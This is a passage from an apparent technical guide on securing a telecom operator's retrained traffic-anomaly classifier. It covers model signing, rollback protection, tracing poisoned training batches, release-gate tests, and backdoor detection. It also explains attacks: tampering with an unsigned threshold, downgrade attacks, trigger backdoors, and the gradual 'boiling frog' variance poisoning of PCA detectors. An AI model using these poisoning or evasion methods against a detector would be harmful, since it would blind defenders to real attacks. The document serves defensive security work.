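| Parent model | Version 12 and its digest | Finding problems inherited from earlier versions |
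| Environment | Container image, library versions, compiler settings, type of accelerator | Explaining differences between two runs |
| Test results | Floods caught, false alarms per day, holdout set used | Comparing versions |
| Approver | Name, date and reason | Establishing who accepted the risk |

The training pipeline can fill in the first five fields automatically, and the test system can fill in the sixth, which is more reliable than asking people to remember. The parent model is easy to overlook because version 13 trains only on April's records, but version 13 starts from version 12's weights and inherits whatever version 12 learned in March.

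### The model registry

Registry products name their approval states differently, but the operator needs at least five:

- Candidate: the training pipeline has registered the model, and only test machines may load it.
- Approved: the model has passed its tests, and a named person has accepted it for release.
- Live: the model is running on the backbone.
- Retired: a newer version has replaced the model, which the operator keeps for a possible rollback or investigation.
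- Withdrawn: somebody has found a serious fault, and no live machine may load the model.

The training pipeline's account can create candidate models but can't approve them. The release pipeline can install approved models but can't change their files. A log records every change of state and the name of the person or account that made it.

These rules depend on the registry being intact. An intruder with full control of it could change a candidate's state to "approved" or replace the weights of an approved version. The serving machine, which runs the live model, therefore needs evidence of approval that the intruder can't forge. A digital signature provides this if the approver's private key is kept outside the registry.

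### Signing a model of three files

Version 13 consists of its weights, a settings file and a script that prepares flow records. The settings file contains the model's name, its version number and the alarm threshold. The model gives each connection a score from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.9 raises an alarm.

A signing program first computes a digest of each file, then lists the file names and digests in a manifest.

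| File | Size | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 12 MB | 8c1f…a903 |
| settings.json | 2 KB | 41d0…77be |
| prepare.py | 9 KB | e7b2…05c4 |

The approver then signs the manifest with the private key, and the program saves the manifest and signature together in a fourth file that accompanies the model.

Before loading the model, the serving machine checks the signature using a public key it already holds. It recomputes the three digests from the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. If any file has changed, is missing, or isn't listed in the manifest, the machine does not load the model.

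Suppose an intruder changes the alarm threshold from 0.9 to 1.1. No score can exceed 1, so the detector never raises an alarm, although its weights are still the ones the approver accepted. The check fails because the digest of the settings file no longer matches the manifest. If the approver had signed only the weights, the change would have gone unnoticed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that alters templates and other files not covered by the signature. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents this attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do so.

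Signing each file separately would also be weaker. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could combine signed files that don't belong together. An intruder could pair version 13's weights with version 8's settings, and every signature would still be valid. A single manifest ties the three files together. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting one configuration file from a signed language model made verification fail.

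A digest without a signature gives much less protection. An intruder who can write to the registry can replace both the weights and the digest stored beside them, and the two will still match when the serving machine checks them. If the manifest is signed, the intruder can still compute new digests but can't sign them.

Ericsson suggests encrypting the digests or sending them by another channel. A second channel works as long as the intruder doesn't control both. Encryption works only while the key stays secret, and if every serving machine needs the same key to check a model, a break-in at any of them exposes the key. Signatures avoid this problem because the public key can be used to check a signature but not to make one.

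Like the digest, the public key has to come from somewhere other than the registry. Otherwise an intruder could sign the altered model with a new private key and put the matching public key in the registry beside it.

### The OpenSSF format and Sigstore

In June 2025, OpenSSF turned this procedure into a standard format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS puts the manifest and signature in a separate file, so it works with any model format and leaves the model's own files unchanged. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends OMS over several older signing systems that handle large models badly or have features that model signing doesn't require. For very large models, the program can compute digests of parts of a file in parallel.

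OMS supports signing with ordinary keys, company certificates or Sigstore. Sigstore removes the need to guard a private key for years. An engineer who uses it logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a short-lived certificate that links the engineer's identity to a signing key. The engineer signs the manifest, and the program records the signature in Rekor, a public log that accepts only additions. Anyone who verifies the model checks that the certificate names the expected person and that the log contains the signature.

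Someone who steals the engineer's login can still sign a malicious model, but the log publicly records the signature. The engineer will find that record only by looking, so Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the software that implements OMS, tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

Sigstore's public service is a better fit for a publisher with unknown users than for a telecom operator. Its log would reveal who signs the operator's models and how often, and the operator's isolated machines may be unable to reach it. The operator could run a private copy of Sigstore, but for one classifier it is probably simpler to keep the approver's key on a hardware device, which the software also supports.

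The signing software was still labelled an alpha release in October 2025. Fields for training data, model version and other details were planned but not yet part of the format, so the operator had to put these in one of the signed files, as with the version number in settings.json. The version record can be a separate signed document that includes the manifest's digest, so nobody can attach it to a different model. In a public discussion of OMS, the developer ralphbean asked whether the model's signature should also contain the digests of such documents.

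### Who signs, and who checks

CoSAI advises signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also advises adding another signed statement at publication. The operator can have the training pipeline sign each candidate automatically and the approver sign it again after the tests. The test machines accept the pipeline's signature, but the serving machines require the approver's. If the operator automates the approver's signature to save time, an intruder who controls the pipeline may be able to get a malicious model signed for release.

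Several large publishers now sign their models. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* says the company signs its Granite language models, partly to get feedback from users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs each model during upload with the uploader's identity. Signing during upload is convenient, but it can't reveal earlier tampering.

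Far fewer systems check the signatures. Kliukovkin (2026), who works on the open-source model-serving platform KServe, reports in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that checking on the download path is still manual. In KServe, a small program usually downloads the model from storage when the server starts, and nothing verifies the model. Kliukovkin has proposed adding the check to that program, and the KServe community was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

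In Kliukovkin's design, any error stops the model from starting. A missing signature has to count as an error, because an intruder who controls the storage can delete the signature file. Another mode issues a warning and starts the model anyway, but he regards it as a temporary aid for migrating old systems, with no security value.

If checking is strict, an intruder can stop the detector from starting by damaging the stored files. The operator can limit the harm by keeping the current version running until the new one has passed its checks, and by storing a verified copy on each serving machine. The machine should verify this copy again at every restart, because another program could have changed it.

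Saving time is no reason to skip the check. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140-gigabyte model, computing digests during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while reading the files again afterwards added 53%. The traffic classifier is about 12 megabytes, so either method takes a fraction of a second. Awkward tools may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that such tools can lead people to misconfigure verification or leave it out.

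### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 9 failed to detect a certain kind of flood, and version 10 fixed the fault. An intruder who controls the model storage replaces version 13 with the complete files of version 9, including the original signature. The approver signed version 9 and nobody has altered it since, so every check described so far succeeds. The intruder can then launch the kind of flood that version 9 fails to detect.

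This is a downgrade attack, also known as a rollback attack. *Security*, part of the documentation for The Update Framework, a widely used design for software updates, addresses it with a rule that a receiver must never accept files older than those it has already seen. The serving machine stores the highest version number it has accepted, reads the new number from the signed settings file and rejects anything lower. It must also check the model's name, since the same approver may have signed a different model with a higher number.

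A new serving machine has no stored version number to compare against, so it would accept any signed version. The operator should set a minimum version in the machine's own configuration, which comes from a system that an intruder in the model storage can't edit. This matters a lot on platforms that routinely delete and create servers.

Two related attacks need their own defences. In a freeze attack, the intruder keeps offering the version already in use so that the detector never receives an important update. The operator can publish a signed notice of the latest version every day, and the serving machine can raise an alert when its newest notice is more than two days old. In a fast-forward attack, the intruder gets the serving machine to accept a very large version number, so that every later genuine update looks old. The machine can refuse any number far above the last one until an engineer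 confirms it.

### Rolling back under a new number

The rule against older versions also blocks legitimate rollbacks. Suppose version 14 goes live and soon begins to miss ordinary floods. If the people monitoring the live model decide to restore version 13, every serving machine will reject it because 13 is lower than 14.

Turning the check off for an hour would let the operator restore version 13, but it would also give an intruder an hour to install version 9. A better solution is to reissue the old model under a new number. The approver takes version 13's weights and script, changes the number in the settings file to 15, and signs a new manifest. The serving machines accept it as an ordinary update. The digests of the weights and script stay the same, so anyone can confirm that the model itself hasn't changed.

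Uptane's *Exceptional operations*, guidance for updating software in cars, recommends much the same procedure. The manufacturer gives the old software a higher release counter and signs it with keys kept offline. The guidance describes this as cumbersome but preferable to leaving the counter unchanged, which would let an attacker choose among all the old versions. The main drawback for the operator is that someone with access to the approval key has to be available at any hour.

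Another method uses a security counter that is separate from the version number. *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes this method for Trusted Firmware-M, open-source firmware for small processors. The counter increases only when a release fixes a security flaw, so a device can go back to any version with the same counter. This works well when the flaws are in older versions, as they usually are in software. With continuous retraining, the newest version may be the dangerous one because it has learned from the newest data. If versions 13 and 14 have the same counter, the operator can easily return to version 13, but an intruder can then reinstall version 14. Reissuing version 13 as version 15 blocks both version 14 and older versions such as 9.

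### Tracing a poisoned batch

In July, an investigation finds that somebody poisoned the traffic in the March snapshot. The registry contains these versions:

| Version | Starting weights | New training data | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | None | January, February | Retired |
| 12 | Version 11 | March | Retired |
| 13 | Version 12 | April | Retired |
| 14 | Version 13 | May | Withdrawn |
| 15 | Version 13, unchanged | None | Live |
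| Not yet numbered | Version 11 | April, May | Candidate |

A search for the March snapshot finds only version 12. The team then looks for models that started from version 12 and finds version 13. The same search on version 13 finds versions 14 and 15. The live model is therefore affected, although the operator chose it as a safe replacement and trained it on no new data. Later training may have weakened the poison's effect, but the operator can't count on that.

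Neither version 11 nor the candidate was trained on March data or derived from a model that was. The operator can reissue version 11 as version 16 the same day, accepting that it was not trained on any traffic after February, and then finish testing the candidate.

The team should also search the test results. If the candidate's holdout set included records from March, its weights are unaffected but its scores may be wrong, and the team has to test it again. If version 12 helped to label the May records, the candidate may also have learned some of that version's mistakes, even without any link between their weights, so the team's records should name any model that helped to prepare a dataset. The log of approval states gives the dates when versions 12 to 15 were live, so analysts know which weeks of traffic to search for attacks that the detector missed.

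The search depends on accurate records, and one missing parent entry would have hidden versions 13, 14 and 15. An insider could delete the link between versions 12 and 13 to protect a poisoned model. CoSAI recommends chains of signatures that connect each model to the models and data it came from, and places them at the second of its three maturity levels. If version 13's signed record contains the digest of version 12's manifest, nobody can change the link without invalidating the signature.

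### What a signature cannot establish

A signature is evidence of who approved a model's files and whether they have changed since, but not of whether the training data was clean or the model works. If an approver signs a poisoned model in good faith, the signature stays valid even after the poisoning is discovered. A signed version record has the same weakness, because the signer can be mistaken or lying. CoSAI's remedy is to stop trusting people whose statements turn out to be false, which helps only after someone discovers the falsehood.

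With ordinary software, an auditor can often go further by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing digests. More than 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, passed a test of this kind, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026). The method seldom works for training a model. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard arithmetic on most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). An accelerator that adds thousands of numbers in parallel may use a different order each time. These differences grow over a long training run, so two runs with the same data, code and random seed can produce different weights and therefore different digests.

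Liu and Tsai found a similar problem in a much simpler step. Many people run language models in a quantised form, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. A signature on the original model doesn't cover the quantised version, which is usually made by someone other than the original publisher. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to repeat the conversion with certainty, partly because the file format has no field for this information.

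They then tried to reproduce files from four of these collections. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight target quantised files bit for bit on one common type of processor. If the operator quantises its classifier to run on smaller machines, it should record such details and sign the converted files as a new version.

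To check the training itself, the auditor has to repeat it and compare the resulting model's behaviour with that of Ericsson's signed reference model. The auditor might run both models on 100,000 held-out flow records and, if they disagree on 40, examine those 40 for anything in common. The operator must set the acceptable difference in advance, ideally from several untampered training runs. The comparison can reveal that somebody swapped the data or the code, but it will probably miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the held-out records.

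### Disposing of retired versions

The operator should delete old models because their weights can reveal information about training records, and because a thief could use an old detector to practice evading the current one. Storage space isn't a concern, since a year of monthly versions takes up about 144 megabytes. The operator still needs some old versions for rollbacks and investigations, so it could keep the last three good versions, plus one encrypted copy of any poisoned version until the investigation ends.

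When a company decommissions a model or system, ETSI requires it to involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The provision doesn't mention weights or set a deadline, so the company's own policy has to cover both. ETSI also requires secure disposal when a company transfers a model or its training data to someone else, because security problems can move with them.

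Deleting the registry's copy of a model may leave others on serving machines, which keep them so that they can restart quickly, and in backups, on test machines and at regional sites. The inventory should list these places. For each one, an engineer deletes the files or destroys the key that encrypts them, and records the date. The version record, manifest and signature stay in the registry, because the operator may still need to trace the model's descendants or identify a file that turns up later.

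Deleting a model version doesn't invalidate its signature. Anyone who copied version 9 while it was live can still present it with a valid signature years later, so the serving machines must keep rejecting old version numbers even after the operator has destroyed its own copies.

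## Security tests before a model is released

Before signing a candidate model, the approver needs evidence that it is fit for release, which comes from a sequence of tests called the release gate. Suppose the operator's training pipeline has just registered a candidate trained on September's flow records.

| Step | What it examines | A fault it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Changes to the training and inference code | A new rule that skips records from certain addresses |
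| Static analysis | Source code or the compiled program, without running it | A password written into a script |
| Dynamic analysis | The running pipeline, from outside | A scoring service that answers without a login |
| Fuzzing | The pipeline's response to malformed input | A record that crashes the preparation script |
| Dependency check | Versions of outside libraries | A library with a known vulnerability |
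| Model evaluation | Alarms on held-out traffic | Too many missed floods |
| Adversarial tests | Alarms on traffic altered to deceive the model | A flood that gets through after a small change in timing |
| Approval | Results of all the earlier steps | A missing or failed test |

### Testing the software

The first five steps are software tests, which Ericsson recommends because a pipeline needs the same care as any other program. Ericsson also recommends interface tests, because several teams often build parts of one pipeline, and misuse tests, in which a tester acts as a user trying to corrupt the model through its inputs.

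Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of random or deliberately malformed input and watching for crashes. Suppose the preparation script takes the logarithm of each port number. Port 0 passes the range check, but zero has no logarithm, so anyone who sends a packet to port 0 could crash the detector. A fuzzer that tries extreme values would find the fault quickly. A month of normal test traffic might not reveal it, because ordinary programs hardly ever use port 0.

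Most software tests either pass or fail, such as a test of whether the script crashes on port 0. If the code hasn't changed since August, the code review from August still holds, though the team should repeat the dependency check in case somebody has reported a new vulnerability. Model tests measure rates, such as the share of floods caught, and the rates from August are weak evidence about a model with different weights. A backdoor learned from poisoned records doesn't change the code, so none of the first five steps can find it.

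### Testing on later traffic

Ericsson advises putting the training, validation and test sets in chronological order, with the validation set used to choose settings. For the September candidate, the team could train on records up to 20 September, choose the alarm threshold on records from 21–25 September and test on those from 26–30 September.

A random split would be easier but would inflate the score. A ten-minute flood might leave 50,000 similar records, some of which would end up in the training set and some in the test set. The model could then score well by recognising that one flood, but in live service it has to detect new ones.

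The drawback is that the candidate isn't trained on the newest traffic. The team may want to retrain on the whole month once the candidate has passed, but that would produce a new model, which would also have to go through the gate.

Ericsson also wants test sets to imitate drift and the attacks that the operator expects. For example, the team could delete one router's records to simulate an outage, or add evening traffic from a new video service, and then count the false alarms that result.

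### Comparing the pipeline with the reference model

The September candidate should differ somewhat from the signed reference model because it was trained on different records. If the team compared only these two models, it couldn't tell whether a difference came from the new data or from a fault in the pipeline. The team can separate the two causes by running the pipeline twice, first on the frozen dataset from the experiment and then on September's records.

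The results of the first run should closely match the reference. Suppose an engineer rewrites the preparation script, and the new version rounds the duration of each connection to whole seconds. Thousands of brief connections then look identical, and the model from the first run misses port scans that the reference catches. By comparing the results, the team would find the fault before using the pipeline on new data. Ericsson says the inference pipeline should match too, so the team should also run a batch of records through it and compare the scores with those from the experiment.

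This comparison has two weaknesses. If the experiment's dataset contained poisoned records, the reference has the backdoor too, and the comparison will not detect it. Data scientists also have to produce and sign a new reference whenever they deliberately change the model's design.

### Why accuracy misses a backdoor

Suppose two candidate models each classify 9,800 of 10,000 unaltered records correctly, a clean accuracy of 98%. The team then adds a trigger, an unusual pattern of packet sizes, to 1,000 records of known flood attacks. The first model still flags 980 of them, but the second flags only 50.

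The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants, here "normal". It is 2% for the first model and 95% for the second.

An ordinary test set would barely reveal the difference. If its 10,000 records happened to include ten of the altered floods, the second model's accuracy would be 97.9% instead of 98.0%. Drawing a different 10,000 records would typically change the score by more than that, about 0.14 percentage points.

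Accuracy can mislead even without a backdoor. If only 200 of the 10,000 records are from attacks, a model that never raises an alarm also scores 98%. The gate therefore needs separate limits for missed attacks and false alarms.

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect on CICIDS2017, a public collection of labelled network traffic. Their trigger was a pattern in the time between packets, which an attacker can control. They planted the trigger in stored examples that their intrusion detector reuses in later training. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but the detector missed 95% to 100% of the attacks that carried the trigger.

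A cruder attack, which changed the labels of stored examples, cut accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%, which any evaluation would catch. A gate with a fixed pass mark of 97% would have let the backdoored detector through, but one that compared it with the previous version might have detected a drop from the high starting accuracy.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

In the example above, the team knew the trigger. Normally it has to search for one. If each record has 20 features and the team tries ten values for each, there are 19,000 possible triggers that use two features and 1.14 million that use three. Testing each trigger on 1,000 floods takes 19 million predictions for two features and 1.14 billion for three. A small classifier can easily handle the first number and perhaps the second, but an attacker can use more than three features.

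*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two better methods. It covers TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020 to research backdoors in finished models.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models to compare against. It could suit the traffic classifier, since the operator can train many small models and plant backdoors in some of them.

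Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour, searching for one small change that makes many different inputs produce the same wrong answer. For the traffic model, this would be a change that makes many kinds of flood seem normal, and an unusually small one would be suspicious. The search must consider only changes that real traffic can carry. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, although it needs much more computing power.

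Neither method is reliable enough to clear a model. A technique that works on one kind of data often fails on another, and TrojAI's teams had to do substantial extra work to adapt theirs. Models also develop "natural" trojans when they learn a false shortcut from untampered data, such as associating cows with grass. A trigger that the search finds therefore does not prove sabotage. The operator should still reject the candidate model, because an attacker can exploit an accidental weakness too.

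*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, gives further reason for caution. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small, simple images, and only about 58% had been tested against an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it.

Abad's team then ran its own tests of representative defences against five attacks, with 2,798 successful runs. On ImageNet-1K, a much harder image collection, Metasift was the only defence that stopped the backdoors while keeping the model useful. But on the mid-sized CIFAR-100, it reduced average accuracy to about 13% even without an attack, compared with 82% for the least damaging defence. The team used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might give better results.

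In a separate test, Abad and colleagues ran three detection tools on poisoned models. The tools found successful backdoors from two older kinds of attack but missed those from Narcissus, a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example keeps its correct label. Such attacks matter to the operator because an outsider can send strange traffic but can't write the analysts' labels. The tests used only images, so detection rates for flow records could be higher or lower.

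If a test finds a backdoor, the operator should discard the candidate model and train another from data it trusts. Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty while preserving a model's normal performance.

### Adversarial training and the SecMLOps experiment

Adversarial tests also cover evasion, which needs no backdoor. A common method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes an input x by a small step:

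x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

Here L is the model's error on the input, and its gradient ∇L is the rate at which the error changes with each feature. The attack moves every feature by ε in whichever direction increases the error. (This ε is unrelated to the privacy budget in differential privacy.) Adversarial training generates such altered inputs during training and teaches the model the correct answers for them.

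The method is harder to use on flow records than on images. An image remains valid when its pixels are darkened slightly, but port numbers must be whole numbers, and a changed byte count must still be consistent with the number of packets. The operator should alter only what an attacker could change, such as timing or packet sizes.

*SecMLOps* contains one of the more detailed attempts to measure the benefits and costs of such defences. It sets out a general framework with four stages: research and planning, design, development and deployment. Eight roles share the work:

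- The business stakeholder sets security policy and identifies legal requirements.
- The solution architect designs the system and leads the choice of controls.
- The data scientist trains and validates the model.
- The data engineer protects the collection and preparation of data.
- The software engineer writes and reviews secure code.
- The DevOps engineer automates builds and releases.
- The MLOps engineer coordinates the technical roles and runs the pipeline.
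- The SecMLOps engineer leads security tests, monitoring and incident response.

The framework's example is a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. After a STRIDE analysis, the data scientist showed that the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) could make the detector err, so the team chose adversarial training. The release policy requires a model to keep at least 80% of its normal performance under evasion attacks of a set strength.

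The SecMLOps team tested the system on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs from 27 cities, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation. Its poisoning attack changed about 10% of the training labels to mark objects such as trees or streetlights as pedestrians. Two evasion methods, FGSM and DeepFool, altered images after training. DeepFool repeatedly adjusts an image to find the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

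The defended version combined CutMix, early stopping, adversarial training and distillation. CutMix pastes patches of training images into one another, which dilutes poisoned examples. Early stopping ends training when results on the validation images stop improving. In distillation, one model learns to imitate another.

The table shows the average percentage of pedestrians missed over a range of false-alarm limits. It covers pedestrians who were more than 50 pixels tall and mostly visible.

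| Attack | No defence | All four defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Poisoning | 21.7 | 12.8 |
| FGSM | 35.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepFool | 38.4 | 18.1 |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2 | 17.6 |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5 | 18.6 |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4 | 22.8 |

The defences helped against every attack, but they raised the miss rate on ordinary images by 1.5 percentage points, or about 15% in relative terms. The miss rate rose more in another experiment, which varied the strength of adversarial training (ε). The undefended model missed 11.3% of pedestrians and settled after 290 passes through the training data. With ε at 0.02, the miss rate was 16.35% after 320 passes, and with ε at 0.04 it was 23.65% after 450.

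The defended system also took 47 milliseconds to process an image, compared with 39 for the original. If the traffic model slowed by the same proportion, the operator would need about a fifth more computing power to keep up with the backbone's traffic.

### How far one case supports the framework

These results are good evidence that the four techniques made this detector more robust to these attacks. They are much weaker evidence for the framework, because the experiment didn't compare a team that used the eight roles and four stages with a competent team that didn't. A single engineer could have applied the same four techniques and got the same results.

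In some tests, early stopping and adversarial training did as well as or better than the full set of defences. In the hardest test, which combined all three attacks, the full set was clearly better: the model missed about 40% of pedestrians, compared with more than 55% with only those two defences. The extra defences are sometimes worth having, but the operator can't assume that each one adds protection.

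The SecMLOps paper presents its framework as a guide for organisations to adapt, and acknowledges that its settings could be counterproductive in other fields. It argues that the principles carry over to medicine, finance and language models, but reports no experiments in those fields. The poisoning test also used no trigger, so the results don't show whether the defences would stop a backdoor. The operator can use the framework as a checklist of who should do what, but the traffic model needs its own measurements.

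### Combining defences

*Landseer* examines whether defences work together. Researchers at Purdue University built software that puts each defence in a container with standard inputs and outputs. The software runs the valid combinations, reusing intermediate results when two combinations begin with the same steps. To find interference, it compares each combination's scores with and without a given defence. It ignores changes below 2% and classes those above 5% as severe.

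Much of the work was getting the defences to run. The researchers surveyed 35, but 11 had no public code and six had bugs they couldn't fix. They used 11 defences in more than 700 combinations, all with one small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

| Combination | Effect |
|---|---|
| Outlier removal before training, with adversarial training | Both defences worked much better |
| Adversarial training, with a second evasion defence after training | Much better resistance to evasion |
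| Outlier removal and watermarking, both before training | No significant change |
| Adversarial training, with backdoor removal after training | Conflict |
| Adversarial training, with differential privacy at deployment | Conflict |
| Watermarking before training, with adversarial training | Conflict |

Watermarking teaches a model a secret response that lets its owner recognise a stolen copy. It works much like a backdoor that the owner plants, which is probably why backdoor removal also conflicted with watermarking.

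How well defences worked together depended heavily on when each was applied. Adversarial training conflicted with a defence that removed backdoors from the finished model, but it worked well with one that removed suspicious records before training. The order of defences within a stage could also matter. When adversarial training followed, removing outliers before adding a watermark gave better results than adding the watermark first.

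Results for pairs of defences did not always hold for larger sets. The second evasion defence improved resistance when paired with adversarial training, but reduced it in a set that also included watermarking, outlier removal and backdoor removal. An earlier method for predicting compatibility without experiments classed adversarial training and backdoor removal as compatible, but its developers' own tests showed a conflict, which the Landseer researchers confirmed.

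The specific results may not apply to flow records or to other versions of the same defences. The researchers also kept each defence's settings fixed, and some were far from what an operator would choose. For example, they used a privacy budget of 50, which guarantees almost no privacy. A stricter budget could make the conflicts worse.

An operator that plans to combine outlier removal, adversarial training and differential privacy should train the classifier with all three and then repeat every model test. It should also train versions that each leave out one defence, to see whether that defence helps. This takes only three extra training runs.

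### Deciding whether to release

Ericsson asks the person responsible for a pipeline's security testing to sign it before delivery. The person approving the model should use written limits that the team set before anyone saw the test results. Without such limits, a team that has spent a month on a candidate model can usually find a reason to accept it.

Suppose the live version catches 97 of 100 known floods and raises 40 false alarms a day. The September candidate catches 96 and raises 25. The analysts might prefer the candidate, but it fails under a rule that allows no loss of detection. The operator can let the approver make an exception, with a written reason and a second signature.

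One extra miss in 100 could be chance, so an analyst should examine the missed flood before the approver decides. If the candidate scored it just below the alarm threshold, a small adjustment and a fresh test may be enough. If every earlier version caught it easily and the candidate scores it as clearly normal, September's records may have trained the model to treat that kind of attack as normal. The team should then keep the live version in service and investigate the new training data.

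## How gradual poisoning defeats a detector that keeps retraining

A candidate model that tolerates slightly more unusual traffic than the live version will probably pass the release gate, and next month's candidate may tolerate slightly more again. An attacker can steer this drift because their traffic helps define what the next version treats as normal. Each small success makes a larger one possible, whereas poisoning a fixed dataset has to succeed in one attempt.

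The experiments that established this weakness date from 2008 to 2021, and the earliest used traffic from a real backbone network.

### A detector that learns from variance

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked a detector that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed in 2004. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many related measurements with a few underlying patterns.

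The detector works with the total volume on each link, which is easier to obtain than the volume that each pair of sites exchanges. The studies call all the traffic from one site to another a flow, so a flow here is much larger than the single connections in the operator's flow records. A flood between two sites adds the same volume to every link on its route, but busy links can hide it among their ordinary ups and downs. The detector looks for it as follows:

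1. Every five minutes, it records the volume on each link. These numbers form a vector y with one entry per link.
2. It subtracts each link's average over the training week.
3. It finds the direction in which the week's measurements vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on until it has K directions. These become the columns of a matrix P.
4. It splits each new measurement into a normal part, PPᵀy, and a residual, (I − PPᵀ)y, where I is the identity matrix.
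5. It raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual, ||(I − PPᵀ)y||², exceeds a threshold.

Four directions captured most of the variance on the network in the study because a few flows dominated its traffic. Normal traffic drifts, so the detector retrains every week on the previous week's measurements.

### A two-link example

Take a network with two links, A and B, whose volumes vary independently, with variance 9 on A and 1 on B. If K is 1, the main direction is link A, so P = (1, 0)ᵀ and a measurement (a, b) has the residual (0, b). Suppose the threshold for the squared residual is 9, or three standard deviations on link B. A flood that adds 8 to link B leaves a squared residual of about 64 and sets off the alarm.

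For a week, the attacker sends extra traffic over link B in irregular bursts with a variance of 10. The total variance on B rises to 11, above the 9 on A. After retraining, the main direction is link B, so P = (0, 1)ᵀ and the residual is (a, 0). A flood of any size on link B now leaves no residual.

The bursts have to be irregular because steady extra traffic would raise link B's average, which the detector subtracts, without changing the variance.

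Real links share traffic, so the main direction turns gradually. Suppose the volumes on A and B have a covariance of 2. Before the poisoning, 95% of the flood's squared size is in the residual. This falls to 85% if the extra traffic has a variance of 4, and to 50% if it has a variance of 8. The residuals of ordinary traffic also grow, which raises the threshold, and at a variance of 8 the detector would miss the flood.

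In the independent case, the detector misses floods on link A even before the poisoning, because they leave no residual. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a dissertation by one of the team, reports a similar weakness in the real network, where traffic between Chicago and Los Angeles consistently left small residuals, which made floods between those cities easier to hide.

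### Why excluding alarms is not enough

An obvious defence is to exclude measurements that raised an alarm from the next training set. The team's full study, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), assumed that the network operator does this every week. The two-link example shows why this defence may only delay the attack.

Suppose the attacker sends the same extra traffic on link B, with a variance of 10, for three weeks. Each week the detector excludes the measurements that raised an alarm, retrains on the rest and sets its new limit at three standard deviations. For simplicity, all distributions are bell-shaped and the extra traffic can be negative, though a real attacker can only add traffic.

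| Week | Limit on link B | Measurements that raise an alarm | Variance on B in the new training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.0 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 2 | ±4.9 | 14% | 6.0 |
| 3 | ±7.3 | 3% | 9.3 |

In the first week, the detector excludes enough traffic to keep the variance on link B well below the 9 on link A. But some of the extra traffic stays within the limit and enters the training set, so the next limit is wider and lets more through. After the third week, the variance on B exceeds that on A, and the main direction shifts to link B.

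This attacker would probably get caught in the first week, when 37% of the measurements raise an alarm, or about 740 alarms at one measurement every five minutes. A more patient attacker starts with less extra traffic and increases it a little each week, so that most of it stays within the current limit. Rubinstein's team named this the boiling frog attack, after the folktale that a frog will stay in a pot of water if the temperature rises slowly enough.

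### The tests on Abilene

The team tested these attacks on traffic from Abilene, an American research backbone with 12 sites. It had 54 one-way links: 30 between sites, plus one into and one out of each site. Each week of data contained 2,016 measurements.

The attacker in the study wants to send a denial-of-service flood from one site to another without setting off an alarm. They control some customers' machines or a router at the site where the flood will enter the network. During the training week, they send extra traffic along the route the flood will take. (The papers call this traffic chaff, but it isn't meant to waste analysts' time, as chaff in the ATLAS catalogue is.) The attacker can't delay or remove other people's traffic, and doesn't falsify the routers' volume reports, because neighbouring sites' reports would contradict them.

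Rubinstein and colleagues varied how much the attacker knew:

- An uninformed attacker sends either nothing or a fixed amount in each interval, at random.
- A locally informed attacker can see the volume entering the network at their own site and adds traffic when it is already high. The amount is the excess over the average, raised to a power that sets the strength of the attack.
- A globally informed attacker knows the present and future volume on every link and can add traffic anywhere. Nobody could do this in practice, but it shows how much damage the method could do at most.

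Local information helped a lot. The locally informed attacker makes existing peaks higher, which adds more variance than the same volume sent at random.

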